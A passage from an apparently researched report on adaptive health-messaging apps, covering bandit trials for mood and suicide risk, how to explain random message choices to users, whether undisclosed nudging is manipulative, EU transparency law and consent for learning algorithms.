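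The team also calculated each person's average from past days only. *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* (Ebner-Priemer, Deserno and Reichert, 2026) explains that many studies instead use the average over the whole study, which gives the model information from the future. The paper gives this as one reason why good forecasts disappoint in trials. In bipolar disorder, observational studies reported more than 95% accuracy in predicting new episodes, but every randomised trial that used phone data to predict and prevent them has failed.

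Forecasts of suicidal thoughts are also much less useful for forecasting attempts, because attempts are much rarer. Suppose a model flags 80% of the days when the outcome it forecasts occurs and 20% of the days when it doesn't. If people have suicidal thoughts on 40% of days, 73% of the model's alarms will be correct. With the 20 events in 9,000 days from the earlier example, the same accuracy would produce about 1,800 alarms, of which 16 would be correct.

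Even when an app correctly detects high risk, a message may not help. In the NIMH webinar, Inbal Nahum-Shani described Sense2Stop, an MRT with smokers who were trying to quit. Prompts to do a stress-management exercise at stressful moments made people more likely to be stressed over the next two hours. Nahum-Shani suspects that people under stress were too overloaded to use the prompt. People in a suicidal crisis could be similarly overloaded, so sending a message whenever risk is high may not be the cautious choice.

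### Learning algorithms for mood and distress

The nearest evidence on algorithms that learn comes from programmes for depression and mood. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (2025), Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues tested StayWell, a 60-day texting programme in English and Spanish, with 1,121 adults. Everyone got a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. One group got only this text, a second also got mental health tips chosen at random, and a third also got tips chosen by an algorithm similar to a contextual bandit. Each morning the algorithm updated a separate linear model for each person, then chose which of six kinds of tip to send, if any, and at which of three times of day, aiming to raise the person's mood rating.

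| Group | Fall in depression score (0–24) | Fall in anxiety score (0–21) | Mood questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips chosen by algorithm | 3.14 | 2.94 | 74% |
| Random tips | 2.50 | 2.10 | 76% |
| Mood question only | 2.66 | 2.18 | 81% |

Differences in symptoms between the algorithm's group and the random group were not significant (p = 0.23 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). After seeing these results, the team looked separately at people with mild depression and found that the algorithm's group improved by 1.18 points more (95% interval 0.10 to 2.26). Among the 546 people with worse depression, who are more relevant to suicide prevention, the groups did not differ.

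The algorithm seems to have learned very little. In both groups that got tips, people received each kind about eight times on average, and nobody received any kind more than 18 times. If the algorithm had identified someone's favourite kind, it would have sent that kind far more often. With 19 options and 60 days, each person's model could try each option only about three times. The trial is therefore good evidence that 60 days is too short for this way of learning, but only weak evidence against personalisation.

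The groups may also not be strictly comparable. The team removed 97 people from the algorithm's group because a coding error gave them the wrong messages. If all 97 were in the original allocation, that group started with about 100 more people than either of the others, which should not happen with the trial's balanced randomisation.

*Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health*, by Kumar, Li and colleagues, describes an eight-week texting programme with 1,100 people recruited through the charity Mental Health America. Separate bandits used Thompson sampling to decide whether a message explained the reason for an exercise, whether it included a link and what kind of interaction it offered. The reward was a rating of how helpful the messages were. The system made 8,521 choices but received only 813 ratings, from 230 people.

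On a scale from 0 to 1, users rated messages about 0.76 on average when the bandit decided whether to include a link, compared with 0.68 when the choice was random. The bandit included a link in 57% of the rated messages instead of 50%, which is too small a change to explain the whole gap. The rest could come from matching links to people's moods, or from differences in who replied. Four fifths of the users never rated a message, so the bandit had no data on what they found helpful.

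In a third trial, a bandit chose one whole programme for each student, based on the severity of their distress. *Brief Digital Interventions for Psychological Distress* (Newby, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,282 Australian students who were assigned to two weeks of mindfulness, physical activity, sleep advice or mood surveys alone. The bandit was updated between 12 successive small trials. Among severely distressed students, physical activity and mindfulness worked best. Only 90 of these 349 students got one of the two weaker options, whereas about 175 would have under equal allocation.

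This is the best evidence that a bandit can steer distressed people away from a less effective option. However, the team excluded anyone with a high score for suicidal thoughts, and the bandit had weeks to collect the result of each choice. The bandit also assigned only 29 severely distressed students to the mood-survey group, which made comparisons with that group less precise.

### When a system may withhold support

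When Leah tells an app that her urge is strong, a trial like the Boston pilot may randomise whether she gets a message. The case for this is that nobody knows whether the message helps, Sense2Stop shows that a prompt can do harm, and most people who leave hospital get no such messages anyway. But because the app asked Leah how she feels, she may reasonably expect an answer. It is defensible to withhold an unproven message, but much harder to defend giving no response at all to someone who reports an intention to die. A team therefore needs to keep its response to danger separate from the experiment.

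One safeguard is to randomise only among options that clinicians consider acceptable. This works well when the choice is between two coping messages of uncertain value, but less well when one option is to send nothing. What counts as acceptable also changes as evidence arrives. If the pilot's result holds up and messages from a person's own plan work better than general advice, sending general advice to someone who has a plan will become harder to justify, but a bandit with a minimum probability for each option would still sometimes send it.

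ViraSafe keeps the safety plan open at all times, so a random draw never removes access to help. *Augmenting Safety Planning With Text Messaging Support for Adolescents* reports that safety planning with follow-up phone calls was associated with less suicidal behaviour among veterans. But Bentley's team built its messages because patients seldom used their plans when risk was highest. An open plan helps Leah if she thinks to look at it, and the draw decides whether she gets a reminder. Keeping the plan open therefore reduces the harm from sending no message but does not eliminate it.

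Human response to alerts is more important, but it depends on accurate alerts and fast staff. StayWell's software emailed staff when a reply contained words such as "die" or "hurt". It raised 20 alerts, and 19 were false, including one triggered by "San Diego". After the other alert, the lead researcher checked that the person was safe and gave them crisis-line numbers. Staff had up to 24 hours to review an alert, which is too long when suicidal thoughts can become dangerous within hours. People who stop replying don't trigger these alerts, so a programme for people at high risk also needs a rule for following up with them, and enough staff to do it.

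Excluding people in acute crisis from randomisation is the strongest protection, provided that the system checks for a crisis at every decision point. Newby and colleagues screened students when they joined, which was reasonable for a trial of general distress, but a survey at the start can't detect a crisis that develops three weeks later. But if every report of high intent leads to a phone call, some people may understate their intent to avoid the call, and the system will then randomise them. Excluding people in crisis also means that researchers learn nothing about what works for them. For people at high risk, it may be better to randomise between two real responses, such as a call alone and a call plus an automated message.

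If a bandit learned that Leah's distress did not fall after messages, it would send her fewer, just as it would for someone who ignored reminders to brush. Fewer messages may be right, but the danger is that Leah would be the patient who most needed another kind of help. The planned trial after discharge handles this better, because it offers more support to patients who respond poorly. Any bandit in this field would need a similar rule, outside the algorithm's control, that brings in a clinician when messages are not helping.

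## What users should be told

Whether Owen gets a message at 6 pm depends partly on chance, and he can't see how the app decides. He might wrongly assume that a message means the app has detected a dangerous evening, or that silence means he is safe. The second mistake could lead him to relax on a bad night.

Some users form theories about when messages will arrive. MiWaves, the cannabis trial, kept the chance of a message between 20% and 80%, but *It felt more real* (2025) quotes one participant who usually expected a message after completing a survey, especially if it had been a while since the last one.

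### Five disclosures

A team can tell Owen five separate things, and each fits in two plain sentences.

| What Owen learns | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| An algorithm chooses | A computer program decides at 6 pm each day whether to send you a planning message. No doctor or member of staff checks the decision. |
| Some choices are random | The program leaves part of each decision to chance, so that it can compare evenings with and without a message. A message doesn't mean that tonight is risky, and silence doesn't mean that it is safe. |
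| What data it uses | The program uses the day of the week, your 5.30 pm stress score and the drinks you report each morning. It also learns from other users' answers, and your answers affect the messages they get. |
| What it is trying to increase | The program tries to increase the number of evenings on which you report two drinks or fewer. It doesn't count what you drink earlier in the day, and it doesn't measure your health. |
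| Why this message came now | The chance of a message tonight was 60%, and the draw came out in favour. The chance is usually 40%, but it is higher on Tuesdays. |

If Owen knows that no clinician has looked at his case, he can treat the message like a reminder he set himself. If he knows that the app uses his stress score, he can correct a score he mistyped. If he knows the app's target, he can consider whether he shares it.

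The target is the hardest of the five to describe honestly, because the description has to match the reward. In LowSalt4Life 2, for example, the algorithm is rewarded when participants open the app, so they should be told that the program tries to get them to open it. "The program tries to help you eat less salt" describes what the team hopes will follow.

The first four disclosures rarely change, so the app can show them once at sign-up and keep them in the settings. It should show them again if the team changes the reward or starts collecting new data. The fifth changes every evening, so it is best shown only when the user taps a "Why did I get this?" button.

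### Explaining a choice that came from a draw

Suppose the app draws a random number between 0 and 100 each evening and sends Owen a message if the number is below 60 on a Tuesday, or below 40 on any other day. A number below 40 would have produced a message on any evening, so Tuesday made the difference only when the number was between 40 and 60, which is the case for one in three Tuesday messages. The app can truthfully tell Owen that Tuesday raised the chance of a message, but it can say "You got this message because it's Tuesday" only after checking that the number was between 40 and 60.

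Thompson sampling adds a complication because it chooses the option with the highest random draw, which is often not the one with the best estimate. *Autodiscover* (2026) uses the dashboard from *TS-Insight* (2025) to analyze one such choice by a system that picks which items to examine next. Option 8 had the highest average estimate, but the system took option 7 because its draw was highest. The dashboard flagged this as exploration because the draw lay outside the central 50% of the estimate's range. The same draw might not have been flagged with a wider range, so the label depends partly on how wide that range is set.

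Owen's app could avoid the label and report its best guess and the chance of sending. Under Thompson sampling, a 40% chance means that the app's best guess is against sending. A truthful explanation on a Friday would therefore be "The program's best guess was that a message wouldn't help tonight, but this was uncertain, and a random draw came out in favour of sending one." Owen may well ignore a message that comes with this explanation. Epsilon-greedy is easier to explain, because the app can tell him whether it followed its best guess or picked at random.

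Teams can explain a single choice by its probability, by the context that influenced it or by the goal behind it.

A probability is exact, and it is the only one of the three that conveys the role of chance. A figure of 60% is roughly the app's estimate of the probability that sending a message is better than not sending one, even if the expected benefit is only a tenth of a drink. But Owen may misread it as the chance that the message will work or that he will drink too much.

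An explanation by context is the most useful for catching errors. If the app says that a stress score of 8 raised the chance and Owen remembers entering 3, he can correct it. But the influential facts are often not about today. In PEARL, Google's step-count trial, these facts included people's weight and age, and the most influential one that changed from day to day was the previous day's steps. "We chose this message partly because of your weight" may be true, but few people would want to read it at 6 am. The explanation can also embarrass people if it appears on a locked screen, where a colleague could read that they had four drinks last night.

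If PEARL had explained every message by the user's characteristics, the explanation would have been false whenever the message was not the model's choice. The team gives two conflicting accounts of its random choices. Under one, about 64% to 73% of messages were not the model's choice, and under the other, about 18% to 28%. These figures allow for the one time in 12 that a random pick among the 12 options matches the model's choice.

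An explanation by goal, such as "We send these to help you stop at two drinks", is short and applies equally to random and chosen messages. But it is the same every evening, so it doesn't explain why Owen got a message tonight and not last night. It makes sense to state the goal and the role of chance at the start, and to show the context and the probability to anyone who taps.

### What PEARL participants were told

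Researchers running a trial have a reason to tell participants less, because people who know which group they are in may behave differently. According to Armento Lee and colleagues, the PEARL consent process told people that their group would affect the type of messages they received, but not which group they were in. This worked for the three groups that got messages, because nothing on the screen showed whether a survey, a bandit or chance had picked each message.

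It worked much less well for the control group, which got no study messages. Anyone who had read that the groups got different messages could work out that getting none meant they were in the control group. In that group 13.5% of people withdrew, compared with 10.6% in the other three groups combined, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Some people in the control group evidently didn't realize they were in it, since they later said they would recommend messages they had never received.

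"Your group will affect the type of messages you get" is also a poor description of getting none. A better sentence would have been "About one person in four will get no messages from the study." This would have revealed little, since people who got no messages would have worked out their group anyway, and it would have let anyone who would be disappointed decline at the start.

### Learning how messages are made

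*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, a 2026 field study, looked at what happens when people find out how a system works. Its app sent participants one message a day about physical activity for 28 days. Each day, participants answered short questions about their mood, stress and confidence and wrote a few words about their situation. The app then picked one of five methods at random, with equal odds, to produce the message. Participants rated the message from 1 to 5 for helpfulness without knowing which method had produced it.

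Every message used one of four techniques: asking people to track their activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the costs of inactivity, or comparing them with others. The methods differed in how they chose the technique and in whether a language model wrote the text. Of 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part, mostly students with an average age of about 22. They gave 941 ratings, about 17 each.

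After the study, nine participants ranked their own recent messages, up to two from each method, with 1 as the best. The researchers then explained the five methods and asked the participants to rank the same messages again.

| Method | Average rating (1–5) | Average rank before explanation | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random technique, fixed text | 2.62 | 7.11 | 6.72 |
| Bandit's technique, fixed text | 2.76 | 7.23 | 6.64 |
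| Language model chooses and writes | 3.79 | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Language model with the user's history | 3.89 | 2.74 | 2.57 |
| Bandit's technique, language model writes | 3.79 | 3.84 | 4.02 |

The language models' messages scored about a point higher, and adding the bandit made no significant difference. The study is still weak evidence against bandits in general, because this one could learn which technique was best overall but not which suited a person's situation, and each of its two versions had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from. The ratings also measured how helpful a message seemed, not whether anyone walked more.

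Much of the gap came from whether the reply addressed what the person had written. One participant wrote whole paragraphs and sometimes got back a request for the number of minutes walked. Another complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." If an app asks for a free-text account and then sends a fixed message, it should tell users beforehand that the message will not respond to what they write.

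Participants also wrote things they would not have told friends, including some about the death of a relative. One said this was easy because the app was "not an actual person". According to *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, an outside company's language model, GPT-4 Turbo, processed what people wrote. Users who confide in an app because it isn't a person especially need to know which companies receive the text and whether staff can read it.

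After the nine interviewees learned which method was behind each message, they ranked the plain language-model messages about 0.6 of a place lower and the bandit's fixed messages higher by about as much. The researchers suggest that people judge a message against what they expect of the method, so a sophisticated-sounding method can disappoint and a simple one can exceed expectations. One participant trusted the learning system more because it seemed to be "trained on more of this sort of data", but the bandit had learned from fewer than 200 ratings and chose only the technique, not the words.

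These shifts are small next to the differences between participants. Some of the change may also come simply from ranking the messages a second time, since no comparison group did so without an explanation in between. The order of the methods hardly changed either, and fixed messages stayed well behind. Still, the mistaken belief about the bandit's training is a useful warning. Sentences like "Our AI learns what works for you" produce that belief, and "The program has 16 of your evenings to go on" is more accurate, though less impressive.

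### Does disclosure weaken a prompt?

A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without banning anything or changing the cost. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, telling Owen how his app works would protect his freedom but make the app less useful to him.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants, that compared a disclosed nudge with the same nudge undisclosed. Disclosure slightly increased the effect of nudges on what people actually chose, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23), which is about enough to raise the share of people making a choice from 50% to 55%. Disclosure made no clear difference to how people felt about the nudge.

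The gain from disclosure may not be real. Small studies with dramatic results are more likely to be published, and Bruns and colleagues tried three ways of correcting for this. Two gave estimates close to zero (−0.09 and −0.04), and the third gave a much larger benefit (0.40). Some of the studies also disclosed the nudge by asking participants to help the researchers, which is itself a persuasive request. Still, none of this suggests that disclosure makes nudges much less effective.

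Other reviews also suggest that disclosing a nudge generally does not weaken it. In one published by the University of Pennsylvania, 38% of 87 tests showed that disclosure helped and 60% showed no difference. Revealing how the nudge works was the only kind of disclosure with a significant positive effect. *Transparency and nudging* also concludes that disclosure generally does not weaken nudges, but finds enough flaws in the methods to limit that conclusion.

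The largest effect comes from *Defaults at Work*, an office experiment in which setting adjustable desks to standing height by default raised standing use from 1.82% to 4.93% when nobody explained the change, and from 1.81% to 11.25% when somebody did. *Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support* reports contrary evidence from the G7 countries. But in that case a government enrolls people, who may object when they think about it, whereas Owen installed his app to get prompts.

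This evidence is only indirectly relevant to a 6 pm message. About 88% of the results in Bruns and colleagues' analysis concerned defaults, where one option takes effect unless the person changes it. A planning message helps people control their own behaviour, and only one of the 117 results was in that category (−0.05, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.01). Nine results on nudges that provide information averaged −0.06, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.06. Only two results came from field studies. The evidence for prompts like Owen's is therefore compatible with a small loss.

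Studies of health messages and of personalised text don't fill this gap. *Impact of a Transparent Easy Nudge-Based Notification on the Follow-Up Examination Behaviors* reports that 17 of 35 Japanese workers with abnormal check-up results attended a follow-up examination after receiving a notice written with nudges, compared with 7 of 34 who received a standard notice. The company told the first group about the nudges, but no group got the same notice without being told about them. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) leaves the effect of disclosing persuasive intent to future field studies.

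An app team could test whether explanations change how users respond to its messages by randomly attaching an explanation to half of them. In Drink Less, users opened the app within an hour of about 13% of messages. Detecting a fall to 11% would take about 8,200 messages, half of them with an explanation, which is roughly 30% more than that trial sent. Testing the sign-up disclosures would require comparing different groups of users, because a disclosure can't be withdrawn once a user has read it.

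### Is undisclosed prompting manipulative?

The case that it is can be set out in five steps:

1. The app sends Owen messages in order to change what he does.
2. It selects them because they have changed behaviour before, whether or not they give him a good reason to act.
3. Owen doesn't know this and has no practical way to find out.
4. To influence someone by a method selected for its effect and hidden from them, so that they can't judge or resist it, is to manipulate them.
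5. Manipulating people is wrong unless something important justifies it.

So undisclosed personalised prompting is wrong unless something important justifies it.

The first step is clearly true. The second is true of any bandit, since the reward doesn't measure how good a message's reasons are. If a message that made Owen ashamed led him to report fewer drinks, the algorithm would send it more often. How much this matters depends on the message library. If the only options are one planning message and silence, the worst the algorithm can do is pick a bad moment. If it can choose among messages that use fear, shame or social comparison, it can learn which one Owen finds hardest to resist.

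Disclosure removes the third step, which is why Bovens wanted nudges to be open enough for anyone to recognize them. It may not remove the whole complaint, because a minority of people may feel manipulated by a nudge even when they know about it, as Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) point out in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*. They asked 1,518 people in the UK whether they agreed to being nudged, then set everyone to donate to charity by default. The default worked equally well on those who had agreed and those who hadn't, so a nudge's success doesn't show that the person welcomes it.

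Most of the disagreement is over the fourth step. A friend who knows Owen well also chooses when and how to say things to him, and few people would call that manipulation. Unlike the app, the friend hasn't tested messages on thousands of other people, and Owen knows what the friend is doing and can ask about it. If these differences matter, the problem is that the app optimises its messages while concealing this from Owen, and it could easily tell him.

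One objection is that Owen chose the goal. This objection is strong if the app's algorithm is rewarded for progress toward that goal, but weak if it is rewarded for something else, such as getting him to open the app. Choosing a goal also doesn't mean accepting every method of reaching it. Owen asked for help to stop at two drinks, but he might still object to a message timed for when he feels worst about himself.

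A true message can still exploit guilt, so another objection, that the messages are true, answers only a charge of lying. Teams also need to check that the messages are true. The field study's fixed text for social comparison told people that many others in their group were meeting their walking goals. The study sent this text regardless of what the others had done, and the language models that rewrote it received no data about the group.

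A third objection is that explaining every message would burden users. At a 60% chance each evening, Owen would get about 219 messages a year, and ten seconds of explanation with each would take more than half an hour in total. People who tire of messages would tire of explanations too. But this objection applies only to explaining every message, and a single screen at sign-up would take a minute.

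The experiments are relevant to the fifth step. If disclosure doesn't weaken a prompt, secrecy has no benefit that could justify it. If disclosure does weaken it, the prompt may have worked partly because Owen didn't understand it, which makes the charge more serious. Either way, a team has little excuse for hiding the five facts. The argument is much weaker against an app that has disclosed them, pursues the user's own goal and sends only accurate messages.

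### What EU law requires in December 2026

The main rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, and the AI Act, which governs AI systems.

| Rule | Applies since | Does it cover Owen's 6 pm message? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13–15: purposes, recipients, access to data | May 2018 | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22: significant automated decisions | May 2018 | Probably not |
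| AI Act Article 5: harmful manipulation | February 2025 | It could, but an ordinary health prompt doesn't break it |
| AI Act Article 50(1): systems that interact with people | August 2026 | Probably not |
| AI Act Article 50(2): AI-generated text | August 2026 | Only if AI writes the message |
| AI Act Article 50(3): emotion recognition | August 2026 | Only if the app infers emotions from biometric data |

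Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an app that collects data from Owen must tell him at that moment why it is collecting them, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and what rights he has. Article 14 sets similar duties when the app gets data about him from elsewhere, such as a tracker company, and also requires it to tell him the categories of data. Article 15 lets Owen ask for a copy of his data and the same kind of information, and the app must normally respond within a month.

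These articles also require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, at least those covered by Article 22. That article restricts decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Nobody reviews the 6 pm decision, but sending or withholding one planning message probably isn't significant enough to qualify. European data protection authorities consider most targeted advertising below this threshold, but say it can qualify when the advertiser uses knowledge of someone's vulnerabilities. An algorithm that decided whether Leah, just out of a psychiatric hospital, got a session with a clinician would be much more likely to qualify.

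Where Article 22 does apply, the explanation must meet a standard that the EU's Court of Justice set in February 2025 (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data the company had used and how. A complex formula is not enough, but the court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

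When an app randomises a decision, different data about the user would have changed only the chance of each outcome. A suitable explanation for Owen would be "If your stress score had been 8 instead of 5, the chance of a message would have been 70% instead of 60%." The app could tell him whether he would have got the message only if it had saved the random number it drew.

For an ordinary prompt, the GDPR requires a team to state its purposes for using personal data and, on request, to disclose the data it holds about a user. It does not clearly require the team to say that some choices are random or why a message arrived when it did. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law, did not change this. It amended the AI Act and two other regulations, but not the GDPR, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would amend the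 GDPR, including Article 22, so a team should check its progress before launch.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that are likely to cause such harm. A message that asks Owen to plan his evening meets none of these conditions. An alcohol retailer's app that learned to send him offers after bad days would come much closer to meeting them. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* dates formal enforcement from August 2026.

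Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* limits this duty to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange, which excludes those that only collect data or give automated responses. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's guidelines also exclude recommender systems. Owen's app collects scores and picks a message, so it looks more like a recommender system than a companion. A coaching chatbot would be covered. The field study's app is a borderline case because people wrote freely and got one tailored reply but could not respond to it.

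The guidelines are not law. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved their text on 20 July 2026 but left formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August, whether or not the guidelines have been adopted.

If a language model writes Owen's messages, Article 50(2) requires the provider of the AI system that generates them to mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Owen may never see this mark. A team that builds a language model into its own app may be that provider. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). If a wristband inferred Owen's mood from his heart rate, Article 50(3) would require whoever runs the app to tell him. That requirement does not apply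 to a stress score he types in himself.

An app built and used solely for scientific research falls outside the AI Act, so Articles 5 and 50 do not apply to some trials, though the GDPR still does. The exemption ends when a team turns the trial app into a public service, and the transparency rules then apply in full.

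## Consent, control and the right to stop

A team can tell Owen exactly how his app works and still lack his permission to run it on him. Most apps ask for permission once, with a single button at sign-up. When an algorithm learns from its users, that button covers four different things:

| What Owen agrees to | What the team can tell him on day one | What nobody can tell him yet |
|---|---|---|
| The app collects his stress scores and drinks | The full list, who holds it and for how long | Very little |
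| A random draw decides each evening's message | The number of draws and the limits on the odds | Which evenings will bring no message |
| The policy changes after he signs | The reward, the possible messages and the update schedule | What the policy will do in March |
| His answers help to choose other people's messages | Whether this happens and whether it continues after he leaves | Whom it will help or harm |

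A single signature works well as consent to data collection, because Owen can read the list of data and object to an item, but less well as consent to randomisation. People who have heard of drug trials may expect to be randomised once, at the start, whereas Owen's signature covers 365 random draws a year.

Because the app's policy for choosing messages changes over time, a user can agree only to a range of possible policies. If the app has one planning message and keeps the chance of sending it between 20% and 80%, the user knows on day one everything the algorithm could do. If a language model writes the messages, the team can't list them, so the user's consent is much less informed. Using someone's answers to help other people resembles a donation. The user gets little from it, and the effects can last after they stop using the app.

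### What participants have agreed to

Drink Less, the British alcohol app, has one of the better documented consent processes. Bell and colleagues published the information sheet and privacy notice that the app asked people to read before joining the trial of evening messages. The app also told people they could opt out at any time and get the standard version instead. They therefore lost nothing by refusing, and 40% of eligible users did not consent.

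Other studies describe consent more briefly. In the HeartSteps trial that *Did we personalize?* analyses, participants "completed a written informed consent to take part in the study", and the consent forms barred the release of data that could identify them. A HeartSteps study with 97 people, listed by Veeva as *Developing dynamic theories for behavior change*, required participants to be "competent to give informed consent" and willing to carry a phone, answer questionnaires and wear a tracker.

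This wording covers taking part, sharing data and leaving. A participant reading it would not learn that the program will change or that her answers may affect what strangers receive. A form for Owen's app could add: "The program will change how often it messages you as it learns. It will also use your answers to decide when to message other people, and theirs to decide when to message you."

### One signature, two stages or a repeated question

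*Just in time consent* proposes splitting consent to medical research into two stages. Everyone first agrees to research procedures such as questionnaires, and learns that a random draw may select them for an experimental treatment. Only the people selected then discuss that treatment and decide whether to accept it. The others get usual care and don't have to consider a treatment they won't be offered.

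Critics alleged that people who were not selected would not know they had been randomly assigned. Vickers (2022) replied in a letter to the editor, and the first conversation does tell everyone about the random draw. *TwiC or treat?* raises a deeper objection, distinguishing consent that meets the rules from consent that amounts to a person's own informed authorisation. It argues that people may agree to every procedure in a study without having authorised the study itself, so two-stage consent needs a formal waiver or modification of the usual requirements.

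Two-stage consent does not transfer directly to Owen's app. It spares the control group a conversation about a treatment they won't receive, but in a micro-randomised trial everyone is a control on some evenings. Asking Owen at 6 pm whether he wants that night's message would itself prompt him to think about his drinking, so every evening would include a prompt.

A team can instead ask for consent in stages, one feature at a time. Owen could start with messages chosen by a fixed rule and, after seeing them for a few days, decide whether the program may learn from him. The delay has to be short because half of the Drink Less users on the random schedule had stopped using the app by day 11. A question on day 14 would miss most people, and the people it reached would be unusually keen.

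Ongoing consent means that the app regularly asks users whether they still agree. A one-tap question each month would add 12 interruptions a year, which is few compared with the 219 messages that Owen would get at a 60% chance each evening. But people often ignore such questions, so the team has to decide how to treat a missing answer. Counting it as a yes makes the question pointless, while counting it as a withdrawal would cut off people who still want the messages. A reasonable compromise is to keep sending messages under a fixed rule and stop learning from the person until they answer.

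For a low-risk app, it makes sense to combine these approaches by asking for one clear agreement at the start, asking separately, within the first week, about sharing, and asking again whenever the team changes the reward, the data or the kinds of message.

### The same experiment as research and as a product

The UK government guidance *Micro-randomised trial* explains how digital health teams can use this design to evaluate their own products. A university and a company could therefore randomise Owen's messages in the same way each evening. At the university, an ethics committee would review the plan, and Owen would get an information sheet and a named contact. He could leave without giving a reason. At the company, he might get only terms of service, which few people read and which the company can usually revise.

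| | United States | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| Research trial | Ethics board review and informed consent under the Common Rule (federally funded research) or the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Ethics review under national law and the policies of universities and health services, plus the GDPR for personal data |
| Commercial app | No general duty of ethics review; consumer protection law and some state health-data laws | No general duty of ethics review; the GDPR, usually with explicit consent for health data |

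The Common Rule lets an ethics board waive consent if five conditions hold:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable data, researchers could not practicably use data that don't identify people.
4. The waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare.
5. Where appropriate, people get the relevant information afterwards.

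The FDA has allowed similar waivers for minimal-risk trials since January 2024.

Owen's app might meet the first condition, but it would have difficulty meeting the second. The Drink Less team asked for consent in its app and was still able to run its trial. Bell and colleagues wanted 2,000 people but randomised 598, and they attributed the shortfall partly to refusals. If those 598 were the 60% who agreed, though, the trial would have had only about 1,000 people even if everyone had agreed. A waiver would still have left it short of its target, and would have put about 400 people into an experiment on their drinking without their consent.

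US law protects users of commercial apps less evenly. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors, but not most apps that people download for themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead users, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to report unauthorised disclosures. Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further by requiring consent to collect health data, unless the company needs the data to provide a service the user requested. Choosing Owen's message is arguably part of that service, but using his answers to improve other people's messages is less clearly part of it.

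Under the GDPR and its UK version, data about Owen's drinking would almost certainly count as health data. A company would normally need his explicit consent, separate from the terms of service, and withdrawing that consent must be as easy as giving it. Companies cannot get a waiver like the American one. Researchers often rely on a different legal basis, such as research in the public interest, and ask for consent to take part as a separate ethical requirement. In that case, a participant's withdrawal from the study does not automatically oblige the researchers to erase the data. If an app counts as a medical device, further consent rules apply to trials of it.

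### Drinkers, patients in crisis, teenagers and people with no alternative

Owen can consent while sober to messages that arrive when he is drunk, much as a patient agrees to an operation before the anaesthetic. But he may lack the capacity to make new decisions while drunk. Under the Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales, capacity depends on the particular decision and time, and a temporary impairment can remove it.

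An app can't tell whether Owen is too drunk to decide, but it can treat his requests differently depending on their effect. If he taps "stop messages" at 10 pm, the app should stop at once and ask the next morning whether he meant to pause them or end them for good. If he turns on location tracking or agrees to share his diary at 10 pm, the app should wait and ask him to confirm in the morning. Permanent deletion can also wait a day, since he can't undo it.

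Some drinkers might want an app that they can't always mute. While sober, Owen could ask the app to ignore any attempt to mute it after 8 pm, because he knows he will try. This would put his considered wishes ahead of a passing impulse. But he may also mute the app because he is at a funeral, and the app can't detect the reason. He can still silence his phone, so an app that refused would achieve little and lose his trust.

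Leah, leaving a psychiatric hospital, can usually decide for herself whether to join a programme, but the request may come from people who control her care. Someone outside the treating team should ask for her consent, and ask again after she has been home for a week or two. The consent form should explain which answers will lead to a phone call, so that she doesn't discover this during a crisis. If she leaves the study on a bad night, the app should stop randomising her messages but keep her safety plan and the crisis number on her phone.

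US research rules normally require a parent's permission and the teenager's own agreement, called assent. An ethics board can waive the parent's permission in some cases. When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR lets children agree on their own from age 16. Countries may lower that age to 13, as the UK has done. Under the GDPR's recitals, preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child should not need a parent's consent.

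Requiring a parent's permission can protect a 15-year-old from a badly run study, but it can also reveal that she drinks or has thought about suicide. Teenagers who most fear their parents finding out will stay away. If an ethics board requires permission, the research team can still promise that parents won't see the answers except in stated emergencies. The team should also ask for the participant's consent again when she becomes an adult.

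Research on young people offers little guidance on how well consent and user control work. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* covers 61 adaptive programmes for people aged 10 to 25, including 24 on substance use and 23 on mental health. The reviewers had planned to compare how studies handled ethics, but too few reported enough detail. Their own approach offers a partial model, with seven young people as co-authors and five others who discussed the findings in a separate session.

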